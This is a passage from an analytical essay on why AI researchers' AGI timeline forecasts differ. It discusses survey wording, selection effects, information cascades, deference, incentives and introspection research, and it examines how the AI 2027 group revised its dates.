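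AI Impacts' figures come from a broader sample but were 21 months old when they appeared, so the researchers it surveyed had seen less of the recent progress than the other groups had. Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an aggregate forecast can move just because different people are forecasting.

Analysts also have to decide how to combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how an analyst fits a curve to each person's pairs and then merges the curves. Both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers give AGI by 2040 chances of 90%, 45% and 30%, the mean is 55% and the median is 45%, so the analyst's choice between them determines whether AGI by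 2040 is reported as more likely than not.

### Do AGI researchers differ from other AI researchers?

The best way to measure selection into AGI work would be to ask the same question of people who work on AGI and AI researchers who don't. Hardly anyone seems to have done this. Müller and Bostrom (2025) come closest in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which surveys four separate groups of experts. But they ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, about a decade before ChatGPT, so it can't show how much AGI researchers differ from other AI researchers now.

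A more recent comparison within AI Impacts' 2023 survey concerns danger rather than dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, reports that only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the median for the whole sample.

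This suggests that enthusiasts weren't responsible for the 5% figure. It doesn't rule out a difference in timelines, since someone can take AI risk seriously and still expect AGI to arrive late.

### Same people, different question

AI Impacts' survey is also the best evidence that wording matters, because the organisers assign versions of their questions at random. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, some participants forecast when machines will be able to do every task, and others forecast when labour will be fully automated. In the latest survey, the median forecast was 2042 for the first question and 2098 for the second, a gap of 56 years. Because of the random assignment, a difference between the two groups is very unlikely to explain the gap.

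The gap is strange because an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though different definitions and ways of asking the questions may contribute.

The word "occupation" may make people think about employers, regulators and customers. The survey asks when it will be possible to automate every occupation, whether or not anyone has done so, but Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If careful reviewers can read the question as being about adoption, some respondents probably did too.

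The definition can also change which reasons people give. Summit attendees had to consider physical jobs, and one said the limiting factor was the development of robots. Someone forecasting AI that can do any job on a laptop has no reason to mention robots. Ruth would probably cite METR's chart if her friend asked about programmers, and something else if he asked about builders and barbers.

People who use a looser definition of AGI may conclude that it already exists. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the poll's definition as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of the researchers said such a system already exists, and another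 44% expected one within five years. The poll is small and its sample differs from AI Impacts', so the definition may explain only part of the difference in dates.

In the Cybernews poll, 54 of the 103 researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but the others' short timelines are hard to explain by confidence in present methods.

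Response format can matter even more than definition. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. When a critic cited this result, a researcher at the institute rightly replied that very small probabilities are especially hard to elicit. Timeline questions are probably much less affected.

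The format of a question also affects the reasons people give. If four people accept the same four reasons but each has a different favourite, they will give four different answers to "What is your main reason?" but identical answers on a checklist that lets them tick every reason they accept. Sotala asked an open-ended question.

### The argument over three scenarios

An unusually productive dispute over wording concerns the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. On average, the institute's experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

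A critic complained that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly. No option described less progress, so respondents might have thought of this one as the minimum.

One of the survey's researchers replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. People disagreed about the slow scenario in both directions, and some thought AI had already reached it. The researcher also pointed out that some of the survey's many other questions allowed for much less progress.

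Another defender argued that most respondents evidently didn't find the slow scenario too ambitious, since the panel had given it only 28%. The critic answered that if the figure had been 95%, people could have said respondents saw through the framing. The critic is right that these answers alone can't rule out a wording effect. The other questions are a better defence. If the wording had a strong effect on this question, its answers should conflict with the answers to the others, and nobody in the exchange showed that they do.

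The critic's second complaint led to a correction. The institute had described the 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress, but the question asked what share of the panel would choose it. One expert might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. If both report the share they expect on average, both will answer 23%, though the first is certain that most of the panel won't choose rapid progress.

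titotal, who had also criticised the *AI 2027* model, took up the point with the institute and published an explanation of the error. The institute corrected its report and its announcement of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

These problems also make it harder to match reasons to beliefs. One panelist wrote that if METR's trend holds, by 2030 AI will do software tasks that take people weeks or months, and considered this moderate progress. Another panelist, who predicted a large share for rapid progress, used METR's results to make nearly the same prediction about software tasks. They seem to have agreed about the evidence and what it implied, but disagreed about how to label that progress.

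### People cite what they know

People also tend to give reasons from their own line of work. Herd, who has a background in human thought, argued from memory and learning. Lifland, a forecaster, argued from benchmarks plus gaps, and the METR staff member argued from METR's own time horizons.

These are only three examples, but the pattern isn't surprising, because people hear about the evidence in their own field first and can defend it when someone argues back. If people tend to cite evidence from their own field, their reasons would vary even if they had all seen much the same evidence, and the mix would depend on which professions an interviewer reached. Someone who interviewed only chip engineers would hear a lot about computing power.

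A specialist might also defer to colleagues on everything outside their field and never mention it, because citing their own expertise would sound more impressive.

### Selection in favour of long timelines

Selection can also work against short timelines. One commenter in a discussion of these biases listed several such pressures: people don't want to sound like cranks, doubting a dramatic forecast makes them seem sober, and many know little about the history of technology. The commenter suspected that these pressures were stronger overall than those favouring short timelines, but offered no measurements and thought it better to examine the arguments directly.

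AI Impacts has measured one such bias. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and they expected machines that outperform people at every task to arrive earlier. With equal participation, the survey's date would probably have been somewhat earlier. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the latest survey think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and journals from which the survey drew its list of invitees.

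The organisers also try to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they take part. They write to every researcher they can find at the chosen venues, offer payment for responding, and describe the subject vaguely, as "the future of AI progress" in the 2023 invitation. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to change the results much.

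Selection can affect which arguments people hear, as well as which people are asked. Some sceptics say that a small, clever community has spent years building the case for AGI, and that no similar community has worked as hard on the case against it. Someone who disagreed replied that academia rewards papers that expose the limits of current models, and that the hours researchers spend matter more than whether they form a community. Arguments against short timelines may therefore be plentiful but hard to find, because they were written as technical results about particular models rather than as forecasts.

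### Do insiders know something?

People in the field may also expect AGI soon because they have better information. Employees of AI companies use new models before the public does and see experiments that are never published. If people join AI companies because they have seen good evidence that AGI is close, those companies will fill up with people who expect AGI soon, but the evidence will be part of why they agree.

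It would help to know whether people shortened their timelines before or after they joined their companies. If most did so afterwards, selection by belief can't be the main explanation, although they might have learned from the evidence or simply picked up their colleagues' opinions. Ruth's timeline shortened after she joined her company, more because of conversations with colleagues at lunch than because of any secret result.

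Outsiders have recently been too cautious on at least one question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Anthropic's Mythos preview had nearly reached both figures before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. This makes the panel's long timelines a little less convincing, but it doesn't show that insiders would have done better, because the survey didn't compare the two groups. The METR staff member, who is about as close to these measurements as anyone, also predicted too little progress for 2026.

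## Do people form the belief first and find the reasons later?

Ruth began to expect AGI soon because of conversations at lunch, and found her chart a year later. If most believers are like her, their reasons may vary because they formed the belief first and each later picked up an argument from whatever they happened to read or work on.

People can form the belief before they have reasons for it in several ways. Someone may copy the date from other people and add an argument later, which is deference. Someone may accept any argument for an early date because they stand to gain from it, or because they are so afraid of it that they can't think about anything else, which is motivated belief. Or someone may form an honest impression from years of watching AI improve, and put it into words only when a friend asks.

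In all these cases the reasons come after the belief, but the beliefs aren't equally good evidence. A copied date is as reliable as the people it came from. A motivated date is mostly evidence of the person's wishes or fears. An honest intuition may be a good guide if the person developed it through experience.

### How a group can agree against its own evidence

Deference can mislead a whole group even if everyone in it reasons well. In an information cascade, people see what others concluded but not the evidence behind it. At some point, it becomes reasonable for each newcomer to adopt the others' conclusion whatever their own evidence shows.

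Suppose five forecasters announce, one after another, whether they expect AGI within ten years. They all start at even odds. Each has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times out of three, so it either doubles or halves the odds.

Ana's evidence points to "soon", so she says "soon". Ben can tell from her answer what her evidence was, so he starts at odds of 2 to 1 in favor of "soon". His own evidence also points to "soon", which takes him to 4 to 1, and he says "soon". If it had pointed to "late", he would have been back at even odds, and we can assume he would have said "late". Chloe can therefore tell from their answers what evidence they both had, and she starts at 4 to 1. Her own evidence points to "late", but it only brings her down to 2 to 1, so she says "soon" too.

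Chloe would have said "soon" whatever her evidence was, so Dev learns nothing from her answer and starts at odds of 4 to 1, as she did.

| Forecaster | Own evidence | Odds before using it | Odds after using it | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Soon | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 (67%) | Soon |
| Ben | Soon | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 (80%) | Soon |
| Chloe | Late | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 (67%) | Soon |
| Dev | Late | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 (67%) | Soon |
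| Ewa | Late | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 (67%) | Soon |

All five forecasters say "soon", but three of the five pieces of evidence point to "late". Anyone who saw all the evidence would put the odds of "soon" at 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If another hundred forecasters joined, they would all say "soon" too.

A cascade starts when a pair of forecasters like Ana and Ben agree. Both are right 4/9 of the time and both are wrong 1/9 of the time. If they disagree, their evidence cancels and the next pair starts again from even odds. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore:

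(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

If 101 forecasters simply announced what their own evidence showed, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Suppose a friend asks Chloe why she expects AGI soon. "Ana and Ben think so" sounds weak, so she may look for an argument. Dev and Ewa may do the same, and the three need not choose the same one. An interviewer could then collect five different reasons, although only Ana's and Ben's evidence contributed to the group's agreement.

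Cascades are fragile if people say more than "soon" or "late". If Chloe had given her probability as 67%, Dev could have worked out that her evidence pointed to "late", because otherwise she would have said 89%. Many AGI forecasters publish probabilities, so a complete cascade is less likely among them than among people who only hear others say that AGI is close.

Forecasters can also publish the view they would hold if they ignored other people's opinions. One forecaster gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. They say these figures are closer to their independent view, because they want to avoid starting a cascade of people copying each other's forecasts. Giving weight to other experts would make their distribution a little wider and its median somewhat later. They admit they can't fully separate the two views, since their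 own comes partly from talking to many people.

### Who defers to whom?

Around 2020, a commenter on an online forum complained that short timelines had become close to the default in the Berkeley rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with LessWrong's. The commenter saw no strong public case for short timelines and thought most sympathisers believed in them because people around them did. Some of the people they trusted wouldn't share their reasoning, for fear of helping someone build AGI, which made it harder to judge how well supported the agreement was.

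Somebody replied that they knew no one like this. The people they knew with short timelines had either thought about the question at length and built detailed models, or got very excited about GPT-3. People who liked to defer to others, they said, mostly had medium or long timelines, because those were the respectable ones.

Each of them was describing their own acquaintances, and both could have been right. People who defer to those around them adopt whichever date is respectable there. In a physics department in 2020 that date was probably far off, and at Ruth's company in 2024 it was close. If the respectable date has moved earlier in many places since the two of them argued, deference should produce more short timelines now than it did then.

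In a later exchange, a sceptic said that many people with short timelines repeat sentences from someone who had really worked on the question, and repeat them because they already have the timeline. The sceptic claimed to be able to tell from conversation when a view has only been copied, because the person lacks what normally comes with one, such as examples that stand up to questioning, open problems and sensible cruxes.

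One person objected that it is normal to change your mind because of arguments you didn't invent, and thought most people do check whether those arguments seem true. Another pointed out that people form most of their hard-to-verify beliefs in this loose way, and that it often works. The sceptic answered that experience corrects everyday beliefs. Someone who leaves wet clothes in a heap finds mould on them and learns not to do it again, but experience has not yet corrected anyone's AGI forecast in this way.

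The sceptic's test is a good way to find out whether people understand their view, but it is less useful for finding out where the view came from. Ruth copied hers, but after two years of reading about time horizons she could discuss them very well, whereas an engineer with a well-founded hunch might do badly on the test.

### Demski and the last person he talked to

Demski said his median timeline depended on whom he had last talked to, which is the clearest first-hand report of social influence on a timeline. He gave this as his reason for agreeing to the debate. TsviBT had told him to "argue or update", and he wanted to see whether he could defend his current view or would change it again.

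This is easy to overstate. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski also names two things that had recently moved him towards earlier dates. One was OpenAI's release of its reasoning model o1, which gave him more confidence that developers could change their methods. The other was an argument in *AI 2027* that language models don't have to improve at everything, because if they keep getting better at the skills that speed up AI research, their other skills can catch up later.

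Even so, someone who had fully absorbed the arguments on both sides wouldn't change their estimate by decades from one conversation to the next. Demski seems to have given extra weight to whatever he had heard recently. He ended the debate with TsviBT less confident that superintelligence would come soon, which fits this pattern but is equally consistent with TsviBT having the better arguments.

### Reasons that nobody will share

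People who defer to insiders often assume that the insiders have good reasons they can't reveal. One commenter compared this with the Soviet response to the Space Shuttle. According to the commenter, the United States said the Shuttle would save money, which was obviously untrue. Soviet officials trusted the Americans to be rational, so they inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use. They built a copy to be ready when they found out what that use was, but there wasn't one.

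An outsider who sees capable people at an AI company preparing for AGI by 2029 can infer that they have good evidence for it. Sometimes this will be correct, because staff see unpublished results. But if the staff are also relying on colleagues who seem confident, everyone may be assuming that someone else has the good evidence.

Another commenter suggested that people who won't share some of their technical views could still publish their probability distribution. They could say roughly how much of it rests on those views and how much on ordinary considerations that they will share. Readers would then at least know how much they were taking on trust.

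Plans can mislead people in a similar way. There are good reasons to prepare for early AGI even if it is unlikely. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution may count for more. The world will also be much like today's, which makes it easier to see what would help. Someone who gives AGI within five years a 20% chance might therefore spend all her time preparing for it. Colleagues who only hear about her work could easily conclude that she expects AGI that soon, and adopt that forecast themselves.

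### Money, status and fear

In 2019, an essay posted online called short AI timelines a scam. It argued that social and political pressures distort estimates, especially towards early dates, and that many people were being taken in. It did not mainly accuse people of conscious lying. By then, 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years.

The essay's first example was money. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. A leader who wants that much money has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI can arrive soon.

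The author also thought AI researchers treated critics in a way that protected optimistic forecasts. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that deep learning couldn't reason, some researchers replied that everyone already knew this, and others said he should propose an alternative. If critics can speak only when they have their own plan for building AGI, the public will hear only about such plans. The author later added that these researchers weren't promoting short timelines, and that some were doing the opposite.

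Critics of the essay pointed out that executives' motives matter only to people who get their timelines from executives. One said that most of the advocates of short timelines he knew worked at nonprofits. But nonprofits have motives too. As someone else replied, universities and think tanks sell advice, and a technology with great promise and great dangers makes that advice easier to sell.

The same critic's main objection was that anyone could write an equally convincing essay about bias in favour of long timelines. We should expect to find pressures in one direction whether or not the overall bias runs that way, so listing them can't show which way it runs. The author denied that an equally good essay on the other side was possible, and said it was fair to present one case at a time, as lawyers do in court.

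Much of the case for long timelines then came from other people. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when earlier promises failed and funding collapsed. They worried that another wave of hype would end the same way, so a long timeline looked properly scientific. Prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, had publicly said that AGI was far away. It was also comfortable to say that AGI was unrealistic but narrower AI would transform industry, since this made the work sound important without raising awkward questions about what would happen if it succeeded.

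Nobody in the exchange measured either pressure. One critic suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been more informative than more examples. AI Impacts estimates that bias probably makes public statements about AI dates too early by less than a decade. Correcting for that could move a median of 2030 into the late 2030s. This would matter a lot to someone choosing a career, but it wouldn't explain the gap between forecasts of 2030 and 2080.

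An outsider can also use people's incentives to judge which of their statements to take more seriously. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and that the head of an AI company would predict it 90% of the time if AGI was coming by then and 80% of the time if it wasn't. If he predicts it, her estimate should rise only to 22%. But if he says AGI is further away, her estimate should fall to 11%, because he had good reason to say the opposite. If a professor is afraid of sounding like a crank, the outsider should change her estimate more when the professor gives an early date than a late one.

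An incentive to believe something doesn't show that a person believes it for that reason. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so a founder may have expected it before having a financial reason to.

The role of fear is harder to assess. One participant in a similar discussion said that people who think AGI may arrive in two years and kill everyone find it hard to stay calm, and then frighten each other. It becomes difficult to question the date without seeming to dismiss the fear. A short timeline can also be a relief. Another commenter admitted that their own focus on early AGI, when it was unhealthy, had been an excuse to avoid hard long-term problems. These are plausible accounts of how people could keep believing in a short timeline when their arguments for it are bad, but they come from a few people's impressions.

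### Do experts predict AI just before they die?

People who hope technology will save them from death may be motivated to believe it will arrive just in time, and researchers can check whether their predictions fit this pattern. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each person's predicted year matched the year they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

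Long before Sotala asked about short timelines, he and Armstrong studied a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950 (*How We're Predicting AI*, 2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and for 55 of those they could estimate when the predictor was likely to die. Only 12 of those 55 dates (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

Some of those 12 are probably coincidences. Anyone aged 55 to 65 with a life expectancy of 80 who says that AI is 20 years away will fit the law, even if they have never thought about their own death.

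AI Impacts tested the law another way. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their life, a 30-year-old would put it about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the same dataset, the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

AI Impacts treats this as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI predictions. It is good evidence only against one wish, that AI will arrive in time to save the predictor's life. A person who wants funding, or wants to work on something important, has no reason to choose a date near their own death. Maes could also have been right about the predictions she collected, because they were about copying minds, which would save a person's life more directly than human-level AI would.

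Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. Such a date lets researchers take credit for working on something that matters, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others.

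The conclusion that experts predict no differently from anyone else came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority was apparently misread as showing whether the predictor was an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism.

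AGI researchers have the most to gain from predicting AGI in about 20 years, which could motivate them to believe it. Equally, people who already expect AGI in about 20 years could be choosing to work on it. The motive can't explain the shortest timelines, because someone who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2029 runs a serious risk of embarrassment.

The older predictions also show little sign that forecasters deferred to each other. In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, a commenter who had looked at the data said the predictors hardly ever cited each other and many of the dates seemed to be individual guesses. This is weak evidence that today's forecasts are independent, because AGI forecasters now read and answer each other constantly.

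### Can people tell where their beliefs came from?

If Ruth tells her friend that the chart convinced her, she may be sincere but mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report accurately on what influenced their judgements. When asked, they work out a plausible cause and report that, rather than recalling the answer from memory.

In a well-known study, shoppers compared several pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. They attributed their choices to the quality of the fabric. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

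An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to Ruth's situation. People wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to, and many came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion and didn't notice that it had changed. A control group, whose opinions hadn't shifted, remembered theirs accurately. Ruth might likewise come to believe that she had always expected AGI soon, and forget the lunches.

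The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues went further in 2005 by getting people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one, and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise defended a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

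Later experiments have also found the effect, although its size varies a lot. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version with participants in Singapore, found that people noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people each saw 15 pairs of neutral faces and 15 pairs of sad ones, with three swaps in each set. They caught 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people caught about 40% of the changes.

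The detection rate depends even more on how researchers count. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the rate for adolescents was about 10% at the time but over 50% when the researchers asked afterwards. Some may have noticed at the time but been too polite to say so, or may have claimed to have noticed only after somebody suggested it.

Choosing a face in a photograph is also very different from defending a forecast for years. Once people in the Singapore experiment had caught one swap, they were better at catching others, particularly when they had been sure of their choice. Explaining a swapped choice shifted people's preferences towards it for a few minutes, but not for days or weeks. If the same is true of beliefs about AGI, one invented explanation wouldn't sustain someone's timeline for long, though repeating it every week might.

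### The case for believing people

Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it as proof that introspection is unreliable are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. *Stranger than Fiction* imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia sees the pair on the right as brighter because of its position, so she gives her real reason even though the pair isn't brighter. Roberto has no idea why he chose it and makes up a reason. Swati thinks the researcher wants her to justify her choice, so she looks for something good to say about it instead of trying to recall how she made it.

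Many people who expect AGI soon may be like Swati. "Why do you expect AGI soon?" can mean "What led you to think so?" or "Why should I think so?" On a forum like Sotala's, most people would probably take it the second way and give their best argument. Ruth's chart is an honest answer to the second question, even if it played no part in how she came to her view.

More recent work also suggests that people know more about their own choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several features, then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between these answers and the weights that best fitted their actual choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly,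 two to three times as many as expected by chance. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that correlations in earlier research typically ranged from 0.40 to 0.70.

Those participants were making choices in controlled settings with the relevant features in front of them. A timeline forms over months or years, and nobody lists the influences on it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought people would report a cause correctly when it was both noticeable and plausible. METR's chart is both, but the confident tone of an admired colleague is easy to miss, and few people would think of it as a reason to expect AGI. People therefore probably overreport the influence of evidence like charts and underreport the influence of colleagues.

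### When a hunch is worth something

Some of the people who told Sotala that they found it intuitive that AGI would come soon, or that they had thought about it a lot, may have based their view on evidence they can't easily put into words. A good doctor sometimes knows that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. If she then points to the patient's colour, she may have picked the wrong symptom and still be right about the illness.

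An experienced clinician's intuition deserves trust because she has seen thousands of patients and found out what happened to them. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts perform better when the task repeats, the problem is fairly predictable, they can break it into parts and, above all, they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasting AGI meets almost none of these conditions, since AGI can arrive only once and nobody has had feedback on predicting it.

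Someone who has predicted what each new model would be able to do, and checked afterwards, has had years of practice. Their feeling that progress will continue for another year or two may be good evidence, even if they can't explain it. But they haven't been able to check their predictions about AGI in the same way. A strong record of predicting the next year's models is some evidence that a person can judge AGI too, but the skill may not carry over at all.

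### Late reasons and true beliefs

Even if Ruth found her reasons after forming her belief, AGI might still be close. How she came to the belief affects only how much her holding it should count as evidence. The chart she found later may still be good evidence, and her friend can examine it without considering why she likes it.

He should care how Ruth found the chart, though. If she had looked at only one and been ready to change her mind, the result would be informative. But if she looked through twenty and kept the one that suited her, she was nearly certain to find a favourable one whether or not AGI was close, so he would need to see the other nineteen.

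The 2019 essay has since had a small test of this kind. About six years later, a participant in the original discussion wrote that they had badly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects, and that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right to call it underrated in 2019. The executives who expected AGI within ten years have not yet been proved right, and they have until 2029. But anyone who had dismissed the promoters because of their motives would have been wrong about much of what followed.

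The variety of believers' reasons doesn't show that they are rationalising either, since overdetermination and selection can also produce it. Rationalisation might instead make reasons more alike. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people explain themselves with whatever sounds like a plausible cause, and people in the same community have similar ideas about what sounds plausible. Just as the shoppers all talked about the stockings, people like Ruth who work at the same company might all mention METR's chart.

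A believer who gave up one reason after another and never moved the date would be much more suspicious.

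## When the evidence changes, do the forecasts move?

Some forecasters have published their dates along with their reasons, and have revised both over the years. These revisions are the closest thing we have to an experiment on which reasons affect the forecasts, because we can see whether a date moved when a reason for it got weaker or stronger.

### What each explanation predicts

If METR withdraws the chart that Ruth likes to cite, she lowers her forecast only a little, whether she has other good arguments or relies on her unspoken claim about present methods. But if everything depends on that claim, a discovery against it would greatly change her forecast and those of colleagues who never cared about the chart. If she is deferring, she waits to see what the two colleagues she admires will do. If she is rationalising, she finds another argument for the same date, or adjusts an assumption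 until the old argument gives that date again. Selection doesn't predict how Ruth will respond, but a group's average forecast can change when its members change, even if nobody changes their mind.

If a forecast barely moves when one reason for it fails, that is therefore consistent with almost any explanation. We learn more from responses to large surprises and from the direction in which forecasts move. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Someone who wants AGI to come soon can easily accept that progress was faster than two of these three groups predicted, but would find it harder to move their own forecast later.

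### The AI 2027 group's dates

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By the time Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 date from the group's model, because he thought the model might contain mistakes he couldn't see.

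The group's rebuilt model of December 2025 then pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, and newspapers noticed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their own medians had moved gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also switched the default inputs on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. The two men's medians differed by more than two years at the time, so a visitor could have seen the date jump although neither had changed his mind.

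During 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

Part of the August change may come from a new definition. The group decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its members hadn't thought much about this before, though some had already been assuming it.

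### New data or new assumptions?

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the April move. The group added three new models to its data and switched to a new version of METR's measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

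A rough calculation separates the effects of the faster doubling time and the lower requirement. From the April 2026 record of about 1.5 hours, a horizon of three working years was 12 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year was 10.4 away. With steady doubling, Kokotajlo would reach his required horizon in 66 months under his old assumptions. The faster doubling time alone reduces that to 48 months, and adding the lower requirement reduces it to 42. (His actual dates are earlier because his model also has AI speeding up research.) The doubling time therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 24-month reduction. Lifland is a useful comparison because his date moved about as far and the update mentions no cut in his requirement. But he started from a later date, and a faster trend moves a distant date more than a near one.

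Only one of the group's three reasons for changing the doubling time was new evidence of AI progress: the newest models had kept up the fast pace. The other two were that METR's revised measure showed a faster trend and that the forecasters had reconsidered data they already had.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models, had impressed him. This is reasonable if the model was doing more useful work than its time horizon suggested, since coding might then be easier to automate than he had thought. But the model's time horizon had already moved his forecast, so if he was impressed by its ability to do long tasks, he counted that ability twice.

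The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner and kept saying so in public and in private. It noted that many other researchers disagree with them. Because this deference is limited and openly stated, readers can discount it if they like.

Other forecasters have changed their views for equally mixed reasons. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one said his views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his own numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He admitted that his views weren't very stable on reflection. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and found that month-long tasks at 80% reliability were four years away, which counted against the shortest timelines. In a 2026 post from Redwood Research, the writer came to expect faster progress because a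 specific prediction had failed, which shows that the earlier forecast had depended partly on that prediction. He had expected the 50% time horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times METR's figure, but it turned out to be about twenty times.

### Why the group changed its yardstick

By August 2026, METR's time horizons were no longer the group's favourite evidence. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, and a model that succeeds at nearly every task in METR's set fails too few of the long ones to show where that happens. METR warned in 2026 that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

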